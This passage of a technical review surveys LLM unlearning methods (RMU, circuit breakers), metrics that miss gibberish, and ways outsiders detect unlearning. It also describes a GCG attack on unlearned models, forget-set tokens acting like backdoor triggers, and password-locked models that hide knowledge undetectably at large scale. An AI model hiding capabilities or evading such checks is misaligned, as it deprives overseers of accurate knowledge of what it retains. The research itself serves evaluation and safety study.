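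They therefore tested confidence directly by having the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recording the largest logit at each step. In the models unlearned with RMU, these values clustered more tightly and around a lower peak than in the original model. This supports their hypothesis, but the probability of the chosen token would be a better measure of confidence than a raw logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if all of them fell by the same amount, the probabilities would not change.

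Their assumption could also explain why Li and colleagues' GCG attack failed. GCG chooses new prompt tokens using a gradient, which estimates how each change would affect the loss. If the activations at layer ℓ are close to c·u regardless of the tokens, the gradient is near zero and can't guide the search. On this account, the attack still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps because it lacked a useful gradient, which could happen even if the later layers still stored the answer.

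### How large the vector has to be

In Dang and colleagues' tests at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, raising c lowered WMDP accuracy further but also caused a large drop in MMLU accuracy. The activations on forget-set text also lined up more closely with u, and at c = 5 and c = 10 most of them pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

The right value of c depends on the layer and the model. With c fixed at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 but had little effect from layer 11 onwards. In early layers, the activations on forget-set text started shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them towards that value. In middle and later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed. Deeper layers were also less sensitive to added noise, so disrupting them probably takes a larger vector. Li and colleagues had to raise c to 300 for Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

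Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target from the original model's activation $h_0(x)$ on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x) - \beta\,\|h_0(x)\|\,u\right\|_2^2$$

The reported results use β = 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original activation at any layer. At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, the variant scored 23.7% on biosecurity and 26.5% on cybersecurity, against 28.8% on both for standard RMU. Standard RMU was already close to the level of guessing, so the gain in forgetting is small. The variant also retained somewhat less general knowledge, scoring 55.0% on MMLU against 56.8% for standard RMU.

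Adaptive RMU's advantage was larger in layers 11 to 31, where its average accuracy was 15.6% lower than standard RMU's on biosecurity and 9.6% lower on cybersecurity. But the comparison kept standard RMU at c = 6.5 in layers where that value is too small. Tuning c for each layer might close much of the gap, though it would require far more trial runs. Adaptive RMU still requires tuning β by hand, but a single value worked across most layers.

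Researchers still compare newer methods with both versions. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP accuracy than RMU and slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

### Why replies on other topics stay coherent

Li and colleagues compared RMU with LLMU on Zephyr-7B. LLMU is their adaptation of Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent method. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score conversations from 1 to 10. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

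| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

LLMU removed little of the hazardous knowledge, but it cut MMLU accuracy by 13 points and reduced the model's conversation score to the lowest possible. RMU did nearly all its damage on the two target subjects. It did not change accuracy in chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn. The comparison may exaggerate the weakness of gradient ascent, since Yao and colleagues designed LLMU for question-and-answer pairs rather than research papers. Li and colleagues did not test NPO.

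RMU's retain loss is part of the explanation. It constrains every entry of the activation vector for every token, whereas an ordinary prediction loss constrains only the probability of the next token. RMU also leaves the layers above ℓ unedited, so if the activations at layer ℓ match the original model's on an ordinary prompt, the later activations and the reply match too. GA and NPO, by contrast, can change weights throughout the model.

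Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in generated text. They measured the *perplexity* of Yi-34B's replies, or how unpredictable the text was to another model, GPT-2. RMU clearly shifted the distribution of perplexities on 3,000 WMDP questions, but the original and unlearned models had indistinguishable distributions on 3,000 MMLU questions, though trained classifiers could still detect subtler differences.

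Like CUT, RMU still damages neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on computer security. The training data includes biology papers to disrupt and Wikipedia articles to preserve, but nothing that shows where the boundary should be within biology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such problems to RMU disturbing all features of the text in the same way, and proposes a more selective version.

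### What the edited model must still detect

RMU trains the same weights to produce c·u for one text and the original activations for another. The model can do both only if its layers up to ℓ compute something that differs between the two texts. So an edited model that produces gibberish on one topic and replies normally elsewhere must be detecting the topic, or at least some of its vocabulary.

This detection extends well beyond the training texts. RMU lowers accuracy on the WMDP questions even though it never trains on them, and it had a similar effect on 122 biosecurity questions that Li and colleagues left out of the public benchmark because they were too sensitive.

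*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can make a model unlearned this way misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. It compares such tokens to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a particular input appears. Its remedy, adding random noise during training, made the models more robust.

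*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* suggests how the detection may work. Each neuron in an MLP has input weights that determine when it fires and output weights that determine what it adds to the stream. Li and colleagues' code changes only the output weights, so neurons that used to fire on hazardous text could still fire on it but add junk instead of something useful. The note's preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. An undergraduate thesis summarised on the blog duahaulaplanh reports a related result in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, where the injected vector was built from features the model had already learned about the forgotten topic.

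Detecting a topic is much easier than answering questions about it. A model could recognise a virology question by its vocabulary without containing the answer, so RMU's selective gibberish is good evidence that the model recognises the topic, but not that it retains the facts. But Li and colleagues concede that, because RMU edits only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. The research note found that cancelling the injected vector mostly restored coherent replies.

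### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended RMU's approach to harmful requests in general. Their method, *representation rerouting*, starts from activations on harmful text and makes them perpendicular to the original model's activations on the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h_\theta \cdot h_0}{\|h_\theta\|\,\|h_0\|}\right)$$

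The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss has no further effect once the cosine reaches 0. A separate retain loss again keeps activations on ordinary text close to their old values.

Zou and colleagues preferred this loss because RMU's loss needs extensive tuning of c. In their tests, steering towards a constant random unit vector failed to converge. Drawing a new random vector at every step worked if all its entries were positive but failed if they were centred on 0, possibly because positive random vectors point in similar directions. If entries are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two vectors with many entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so the target's direction stays fairly stable. Vectors centred on 0 have no common direction for the model to learn.

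The rerouting loss doesn't set a target length for the activations, but they often became much larger anyway, as under RMU. Zou and colleagues wanted to interrupt harmful replies regardless of the prompt, so the trigger differs from RMU's. When a model already refused harmful requests, they trained it on harmful replies with the requests removed. In one test, they wrote the start of a dangerous reply for the model, and its activations changed sharply before it generated any words itself.

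Across ten test settings, nine of them attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 38.1% of harmful requests before this training and 3.8% after it. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. A meaningless reply counts as a success for the training because the test measures only whether the model provided the harmful content.

Zou and colleagues designed their method to allow incoherent output. Their stated aim is to redirect harmful processes "towards incoherent or refusal representations", and they want the new activations to be as unhelpful as possible for the harmful task. They also propose a more polite version, in which a monitor detects the change in activations, stops the reply and displays a message saying the request is considered harmful. They left steering towards a refusal or an end-of-text token to future work.

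Gibberish is easier to defend here, as in Yao and colleagues' work, because the model doesn't have to match a retrained one. In a comment on the research note, one of the WMDP paper's authors wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning and suggested that "circuit breaking" might describe it better.

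## How is gibberish measured, and why did standard scores miss it?

NPO passed TOFU's test of forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and again when Mekala and colleagues repeated the test with 20 authors to forget. But Mekala and colleagues also checked the model's replies, and only about 20% were sensible and consistent with the question. TOFU's test missed this because it doesn't use the replies.

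### The truth ratio

For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the true answer and five false answers in a similar format. One question is about the genre that Carmen Montenegro, an invented author, mainly writes in. The genre is historical fiction in the paraphrase and romance in one of the false answers. The researchers used a paraphrase because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

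The *truth ratio* is the average probability of the false answers divided by the probability of the paraphrase:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

q is the question, ã is the paraphrase, each â is a false answer, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent converts the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. A low ratio means the model assigns a higher per-token probability to the true answer than to the false ones.

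The invented numbers below show how a model that writes gibberish can get the same ratio as a retrained one.

| Model | True answer, per token | False answers, per token | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Writes gibberish | 0.000020 | 0.000018 | 0.9 |

The third model would almost never write any of these sentences, but the score doesn't reflect this because the division cancels any factor that lowers all six probabilities equally. The formula also has no term for the text the model writes instead.

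### Forget quality

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \sup_x \left|F_U(x) - F_R(x)\right|, \qquad p = 2e^{-nD^2}$$

The second formula follows from the one Maini and colleagues give when both models answer the same n questions. The p-value is TOFU's forget quality score. With 20 authors, and so 400 questions, the score drops below 0.05 once the gap exceeds about 0.10. With two authors, and so only 40 questions, the score stays at or above 0.05 for gaps of up to 0.30.

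Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio because absolute probabilities can differ even between models retrained with different random seeds. When they compared pairs of models never trained on the forget-set authors, the p-values were high, as they should be, ranging from 0.77 to 0.99.

They also noted that gibberish could be a problem, because a model that writes random words may give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities and so match the retrained model's truth ratio. But in one of their checks, the test did distinguish a model with random weights from the retrained models. This is probably because a model with no preference among the answers has a ratio near 1 on every question, while a retrained model's ratios vary.

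Maini and colleagues expected model utility to catch any gibberish that forget quality missed. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three for each of three sets of questions, so a single score near zero pulls the mean down sharply. However, none of those questions come from the forget set, so model utility can detect catastrophic collapse but not gibberish confined to the forgotten authors.

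ROUGE compares the model's own replies with the old answers, but researchers usually treat lower overlap on the forget set as better, so a reply like "Running running running" counts as excellent forgetting. Mekala and colleagues similarly criticize RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning famous people, for having no retrained model to show how low a score should go.

### Forget utility and cleanness

Mekala and colleagues introduced two scores based on the replies. For forget utility, GPT-4o mini judges whether each reply is coherent and consistent with the question. A reply can pass even if its facts are wrong, and a clear refusal passes. A reply that changes a name fails even if it is fluent, such as a sentence about "Mohit Khasranav" when the question was about Mohit Khasran.

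The other score uses a small public classifier, built on the language model DistilBERT, to estimate the probability that a text is not gibberish. Mekala and colleagues call this probability *text cleanness*. They compute it for every reply from the unlearned and retrained models and compare the two sets of values with the same KS test. The resulting p-value is *cleanness indistinguishability*, and a low value means that the two models' replies differ in cleanness.

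These are their results for Llama 2 with 20 authors to forget, averaged over three random seeds for the unlearning methods. All of those methods except plain GA include a retain loss.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility | Mean cleanness | Cleanness p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
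| Plain GA | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| GA with a retain loss | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Trained towards "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Trained towards invented answers | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

NPO looks almost perfect on TOFU's two original scores. Its forget quality is far above 0.05, and its model utility is slightly higher than the retrained model's. Only the scores based on its replies show a problem. A second table in the same paper, which compares losses, lists NPO's forget utility as 0.52 instead of 0.20, but both figures are far below the retrained model's 1.00.

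Plain GA has a high forget utility because it forgot so little. By the formula above, its forget quality corresponds to a gap of about 0.20 from the retrained model, compared with 0.34 before unlearning and 0.05 for NPO. A model that still gives many of its old answers writes good sentences. GPT-4o mini doesn't check whether those sentences contain the forgotten fact, so the original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 1.00.

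Mekala and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the one with the best balance of model utility and forget quality. This probably favoured a mild GA run, because without a retain loss, a more aggressive run would have destroyed model utility. They did not consider forget utility or cleanness when choosing settings for any method, so a different NPO setting might have produced better replies but somewhat lower original scores.

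### When a classifier and a judge model disagree

About 80% of NPO's replies failed GPT-4o mini's forget-utility check, but the classifier gave its replies a mean cleanness of 0.72. The cleanness p-value implies that, at any cutoff between clean text and gibberish, NPO's share of gibberish exceeds the retrained model's by at most about 27 percentage points. Many of the other failures were probably grammatical sentences that changed the author's name or didn't answer the question. The classifier may also have missed some gibberish.

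Forget utility therefore measures whether a user would find a reply acceptable, not how often replies are gibberish. That is the right test for the claim that unlearning makes the model less useful. The classifier comes closer to measuring gibberish itself, and Mekala and colleagues suggest mean cleanness as a cheaper substitute for a judge model. But the classifier scores the reply without the question, so it can't detect a well-written reply about the wrong person.

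A low cleanness p-value means that a model differs from the retrained model, which matters for detecting unlearning, but the difference need not be gibberish. The p-value was only 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the model before unlearning, although all of that model's replies were sensible. With two authors to forget, the model trained to say "I don't know" had a perfect forget utility and a mean cleanness of 0.95, but its p-value was 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, probably because short refusals get slightly different classifier scores from full sentences about an author.

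The p-value also depends heavily on the number of questions, as the NPO results show.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget utility | Mean cleanness | Cleanness p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

When the number of authors rises from 10 to 20, the p-value falls by a factor of about a million, but the underlying gap hardly changes, from about 0.28 to 0.27. The p-value falls because the larger sample makes the same gap more certain. For two authors, the p-value varied so much between the three seeds that the average is not very informative. Mean cleanness is a better guide to how much gibberish there is.

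### Why perplexity can mislead

Perplexity is a common measure of fluency and needs no judge model. A second language model reads the reply and assigns a probability to each of its N tokens, given the tokens before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i|x_{<i})\right)$$

A jumble of word fragments gets a high perplexity because it is hard to predict, but a loop such as "Liter Liter Liter" gets a low one because it is easy to predict after the first few repetitions. If the first five tokens of a 50-token reply each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the other 45 repeat a word with a probability of 0.95 each, the perplexity is about 2.1. A normal sentence whose tokens have an average probability of 1 in 20 scores 20, so by this measure the loop is far more fluent.

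Mekala and colleagues tried perplexity but rejected it because the second model gave high probabilities to repetitive nonsense. They had generated the replies with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. Perplexity can still reveal unusual text if researchers look for both lower and higher values than normal. Chen and colleagues did this by comparing the whole distributions of perplexities from the original and unlearned models.

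Some papers instead report the perplexity of the *correct answer* under the unlearned model. This doesn't measure the model's fluency, because it scores a supplied sentence, as the truth ratio does, rather than text the model generated.

### Repetition counts and replies near the forgotten topic

The simplest alternative is to count replies that are visibly broken. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call a reply degenerate if it is empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. They ran two tests with harmless MMLU questions. In the first, they replaced an answer option with a term related to the forgotten subject, such as SARS-CoV-2 in a question about scars. In the second, they put a WMDP question before the harmless one. Each test had 500 questions, and the models wrote up to 32 tokens with greedy decoding.

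The table gives their results. The last two columns are for the test with a WMDP question in front, and the final column gives the ROUGE score of each reply against the original model's.

| Model | Degenerate, altered option | Degenerate, WMDP question first | Perplexity of correct answer | Overlap with original reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 4.2 | 100% |
| GA | 100% | 100% | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 0% |
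| GA with a retain loss | 100% | 100% | 5.0 × 10⁴² | 0% |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 6.8 | 28% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.2% | 1.8% | 240,000 | 14% |
| Ling and colleagues' method | 0.2% | 0% | 4.2 | 44% |

These rates measure how often unlearning damages answers to harmless questions related to the forgotten topic. They don't include replies to forget-set questions, so RMU can score 0% even though it produces gibberish on hazardous questions.

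The count also misses a lot of nonsense. In a separate example, Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model which blood cells carry oxygen, after an introductory note about biosecurity. The model began a sentence about a group of people involved in three accidents in 2019. That reply is neither empty nor repetitive, so a repetition count would probably pass it, while a judge model given the question would reject it. RMU's replies overlapped only 28% with the original model's, which suggests that they often strayed from the question.

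The perplexity of a correct answer is a poor guide to the text the model writes. In the version of RMU with adversarial training, the correct answer had become extremely improbable, but fewer than 2% of the replies were degenerate.

Multiple-choice tests can miss severely broken replies. On Zephyr-7B, GA with a retain loss reduced MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 50.8%, but it reduced the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 34.8 to 0.0. Ling and colleagues used the TruthfulQA test in OpenUnlearning, a toolkit that combines methods and metrics from several unlearning benchmarks. This version scores open-ended replies by whether they agree in meaning with true reference answers. Fluent but false replies can also fail, so the score detects gibberish only indirectly.

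### Fluency after many deletion requests

*ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning methods on repeated deletion requests. The benchmark has 1,000 invented people, described in medical reports and labour contracts, and the models read images of these documents as well as text. Each method has to forget seven people at a time, in 100 successive tasks.

A judge model, Qwen3.5-Flash, rates the fluency of each reply, regardless of whether the content is correct. It gives 0 for unreadable text, 1 for understandable but unnatural text, and 2 for natural text. Wang and colleagues introduced this score to detect models that were collapsing into repeated characters or garbled text. They tested two models of about 7 billion parameters each, but the table of fluency scores doesn't identify which one it describes.

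| Method | Forget set, 50 tasks | Retain set, 50 tasks | Forget set, 100 tasks | Retain set, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with an ordinary retain loss | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| GA with a KL retain loss | 0.45 | 1.91 | 0.37 | 1.84 |
| MANU | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MMUnlearner | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.83 |

MANU, which prunes neurons, and MMUnlearner are designed for models that process images. Plain GA and NPO have no scores because their training became unstable or the models collapsed.

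After unlearning using GA with a KL loss, the model wrote fluently about the people it should remember (the retain set), but its output about those it should forget (the forget set) was mostly unreadable. Wang and colleagues describe the model's output as relatively fluent, which is true only for the retain set. On TOFU, Xu and colleagues found that nearly all replies were unreadable on both sets after training with the same kind of objective, so the pattern depends on the model, the data and the training settings as well as the loss.

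MANU reduced fluency equally on the forget and retain sets. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two models, accuracy on forget-set questions about the document images was 24.2% after 100 tasks, compared with 65.8% without unlearning. That drop alone would look like successful forgetting, but accuracy on the retain set also fell, to 23.8%. Together with the low fluency on both sets, this suggests general damage instead of selective forgetting.

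## Can an outsider tell from the replies that something was unlearned?

Most of the scores above use the forget set or compare the model with a retrained one, and an outsider normally has neither. But anyone who can query the model can see its replies, and anyone can examine its weights if the developer has published them. An outsider might try to infer three things from these.

| Inference | What the outsider needs |
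|---|---|
| The model has undergone unlearning | Replies or activations from the model, plus labelled examples from original and unlearned models |
| A particular prompt concerns forgotten material | The prompt, plus an estimate of how the model would respond if nobody had made it forget |
| What the forgotten material was | A way to generate plausible subjects, plus a sign that separates the forgotten ones from the rest |

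If a model replies to every prompt with gibberish, something has clearly gone wrong with it, but the replies don't reveal which subject the developer tried to remove. If it writes gibberish only about virology, anyone who asks about virology can guess that this was the subject. The gibberish still doesn't reveal the answers to the forgotten questions, which take a different kind of attack to recover.

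### The Streisand effect

Researchers had this worry before LLMs were in wide use. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) studies forgetting in image classifiers. One of its examples is a system that recognises handwritten digits and has to forget the digit 9. Deleting the output for 9 would give every picture of a 9 a random label from 0 to 8, but the network might still contain information about 9s. The paper also warns that an earlier definition of forgetting, based on changes in the loss, could lead to a "Streisand effect", in which the attempt to remove an example makes it more noticeable.

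Their own definition compares distributions. Let D be the full training data, $D_r$ the data without the forget set, and S(w) the weights after unlearning. $S_0(w)$ is the result of some procedure that doesn't depend on the forget set, applied to a model trained only on $D_r$. The function f is whatever the observer computes from the weights. Forgetting is perfect for that observer if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(P(f(S(w))\,|\,D)\;\|\;P(f(S_0(w))\,|\,D_r)\right) = 0$$

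The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Golatkar and colleagues proved that, whatever f is, this divergence can't exceed the divergence between the weights. Reading a model's replies is one choice of f. Indistinguishable weights therefore guarantee indistinguishable replies, but the converse doesn't hold.

They also proved that the observer can get no more information about the forget set than the expected divergence. Gibberish would produce a large divergence, which means that information could leak but doesn't show that it does. Replacing all the weights with a constant would ruin the model but satisfy the definition perfectly, because the result would be the same whatever the forget set was.

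### Comparing the model before and after

An outsider who kept a copy of the earlier model can compare it with the unlearned one. Min Chen, Zhikun Zhang and others described this attack in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021). It is a form of *membership inference*, which tests whether a given example was in the training data. If the two models respond very differently to one person's record but similarly to other records, that record was probably among the deleted ones.

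*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing the original and unlearned models identified deleted examples better than ordinary membership inference on the original model, and that the attacks carried over to LLMs. In the image-classifier experiments, the unlearned models came from retraining, which is the standard for successful unlearning. Even retraining gives no protection against someone who has both versions, because a retrained model is supposed to respond differently to the deleted examples. The paper also found that many examples in the retain set became easier to identify after unlearning.

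### Why a high loss is as revealing as a low one

An outsider who lacks the earlier version of the model can compare the current model's loss on a passage with the loss expected from models that never trained on it. In ordinary membership inference, an unusually low loss suggests that the model trained on the passage. Gradient ascent removes that sign, but it can push the loss unusually high, which suggests that the passage was unlearned.

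Suppose that models never trained on a passage have an average loss of 3.0 per token on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with a loss of 1.0 is ten standard deviations below average, so it probably remembers the passage. A model with a loss of 8.0 is 25 standard deviations above average, which is even stronger evidence that someone trained it against the passage. A test that flags only unusually low losses would miss the second model, but one that also flags unusually high losses would catch both.

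*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compared losses in this way, estimating the distributions from many models. The models unlearned either random strings or natural-language text containing personal details. For the random strings, by the second pass, the losses on forgotten examples largely overlapped with those of models never trained on them, and the attack's success dropped sharply. For the personal details, the two distributions converged slowly, and the attack was still almost 80% accurate after ten passes.

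The benchmark MUSE (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a score for *privacy leakage*. A membership test ranks passages by how familiar they seem to the model. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random forget-set passage above a random passage the model never trained on, so 0.5 means that the test can't tell them apart. The score compares the unlearned and retrained models:

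$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.9 scores 80%, and one with an AUC of 0.1 scores −80%. An attacker could reverse the second model's ranking and be right 90% of the time, even though an AUC of 0.1 may look like excellent forgetting. MUSE therefore treats any large distance from zero as a leak, whether it comes from too little forgetting or too much.

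Membership tests on LLMs are also noisy. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) does not use them, noting that the strongest tests require training up to hundreds of comparison models, and that the results of Min-K% Prob, which MUSE uses and which takes less compute, vary a lot with the random choice of passages. Min-K% Prob also separates forgotten from unseen passages better when the two sets differ in some other way, such as their date. Subtracting the retrained model's AUC should remove part of this effect, because the retrained model is tested on the same two sets.

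*ForgetMark* (2026) uses the abnormally low probabilities as a hidden mark of ownership. The owner picks questions that the original model answers confidently and makes the model forget the answers. If a suspected copy assigns those answers very low probabilities, it is probably derived from the owner's model, because an unmarked model would be unlikely to do the same. The mark stays hidden because outsiders don't know which questions to ask.

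### Detecting unlearning from ordinary replies

These tests are of little use to an outsider who doesn't know what the model might have forgotten. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether replies to unrelated prompts would reveal unlearning. They made two unlearned versions of each of four models, one with RMU and one with NPO, to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. For each version, they trained a classifier to distinguish its replies from the original model's. Each classifier was a small neural network on top of an existing language model that converts text into vectors.

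The training data came from 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. The researchers tested the classifier on 355 new questions from each benchmark and on 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general chat requests. They also trained classifiers on the model's final activations, which are available to anyone with the weights. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The last two columns show the lowest accuracy across the three test sets.

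| Model | RMU text, WMDP | RMU text, MMLU | RMU text, UltraChat | RMU activations, lowest | NPO text, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

RMU's gibberish probably accounts for most of the high accuracy on WMDP questions. For Zephyr-7B, it was the only useful evidence in the replies, since the classifier did little or no better than guessing on the other prompts. The other three models also left traces in ordinary replies, but apparently of a different kind, since a classifier that has learned to recognise gibberish is evidently little help with fluent replies. When Chen and colleagues trained classifiers only on WMDP replies, accuracy on MMLU replies fell to between 52% and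 54% for the three smaller models and to 61% for Yi-34B.

These accuracies are for single replies, but an outsider can collect many. If a classifier is right 67.6% of the time and its errors are independent and equally common for both kinds of model, a majority vote over 101 replies would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Real errors won't be fully independent, but modest accuracy per reply can still be enough to identify a model. Collecting more replies would not help for RMU on Zephyr-7B, where accuracy on UltraChat is 50.1%, about the same as chance.

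Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The table partly supports this, but it covers only four models from different families, and on ordinary prompts unlearning was slightly easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B than in Qwen2.5-14B. The retain loss in RMU also had a weight of at least 1,200 for the two smaller models but only 350 for the two larger ones. The lower weight may have let more of the disruption reach the larger models' ordinary replies.

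Models unlearned with NPO are detected almost perfectly, partly because NPO damages them in general. Yi-34B's MMLU accuracy fell from 72.4% to 41.5% after NPO, and its sample reply to an ordinary public health question was a string of reserved vocabulary markers that should never appear in text. Zephyr-7B answered an economics question with a few common words and stray commas. Across 3,000 MMLU prompts, the NPO version of Yi-34B shared almost no words with the original model in its replies.

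Lost accuracy doesn't fully explain why NPO replies are so easy to detect, though. Qwen2.5-14B lost only about five points on MMLU, and the classifier still recognised its NPO replies at least 99.4% of the time. Its writing may have been worse than its multiple-choice score suggests. A gentler NPO run that left ordinary replies intact would test more fairly whether NPO itself is so easy to detect.

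### What the activations show

A classifier could detect RMU from a model's activations even where it could not from the text. On MMLU questions, its accuracy for Zephyr-7B rose from 53.7% with text to 98.6% with activations. To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues plotted the original and unlearned models' activations along the directions in which they varied most. RMU had shifted the activations in the layers it edits, most clearly in Yi-34B. In the final layer, they saw no shift along the main direction, but a method that can follow curved patterns separated the two models' activations. That method had access to the labels, which makes separation easier to find, so the classifier's accuracy on new prompts is stronger evidence.

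The result also shows that the edit can be detectable even when replies on other subjects are coherent. A classifier given thousands of inputs can detect it from a small systematic difference in the activations.

All these classifiers compare unlearned models with their originals. WMDP has no retrained model, so the experiments can't show whether the unlearned versions differ from a model that never had the knowledge. Mekala and colleagues' cleanness comparison tests this on TOFU. Chen and colleagues also didn't include models fine-tuned for some other purpose, such as better coding, so it is unclear how far the classifiers detect unlearning rather than any change to the weights.

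### Detecting unlearning in an unfamiliar model

To train one of these classifiers, an outsider needs labelled replies from both the original and unlearned versions of a model. Anyone with those labels already knows which version was unlearned, so a classifier is useful only if it works on models it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues tested this with the activation classifiers for RMU, using a mixture of WMDP questions and unrelated prompts.

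| Trained on | Tested on Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99.9% | 75.0% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0% | 99.6% | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Yi-34B | 94.2% | 75.3% | 95.4% | 99.9% |

Three of the classifiers transferred well to each other's models and less well to Llama-3.1-8B. The one trained on Llama was nearly useless on the other models. The models have activation vectors of different sizes, so the researchers had to compress or pad them, which may partly explain the poor transfer. All the models had unlearned the same subject.

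Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, varied both the model and the subject. They studied *password-locked* models, which answer questions on a given subject only if the prompt contains a password. They made some of these models with unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and DPO, and others by instructing the model in its prompt to hide its knowledge of the subject. The hidden subjects were harmless ones such as athletes, cities and wars. They then ran a classifier on short stories that each model wrote on themes unrelated to its hidden subject.

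For models made with the gradient-based methods, the classifier was over 95% accurate even though its training data came only from other models and other subjects. Ashok and colleagues attribute this to worse writing. The stories were less predictable to another language model and contained fewer distinct three-word sequences, averaging 228 versus 314 for the prompt-based models. Ten computer science students did worse than the classifier. They correctly identified 70% of examples from a DPO model and often disagreed about which examples came from that model.

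Prompt-based concealment was much harder to detect than gradient-based concealment, which was easy to identify because training had damaged the models' writing. A large model prompted to conceal the same kind of knowledge could still write normally. On 8-billion-parameter models, the classifier often failed when both the model and the subject were new to it. On models of 70 billion parameters or more, it did no better than chance, even after training on the same model's replies. Yet every password-locked model still has the hidden knowledge, because the password brings it back, so how easily an observer can detect concealment doesn't show how much the model has retained.

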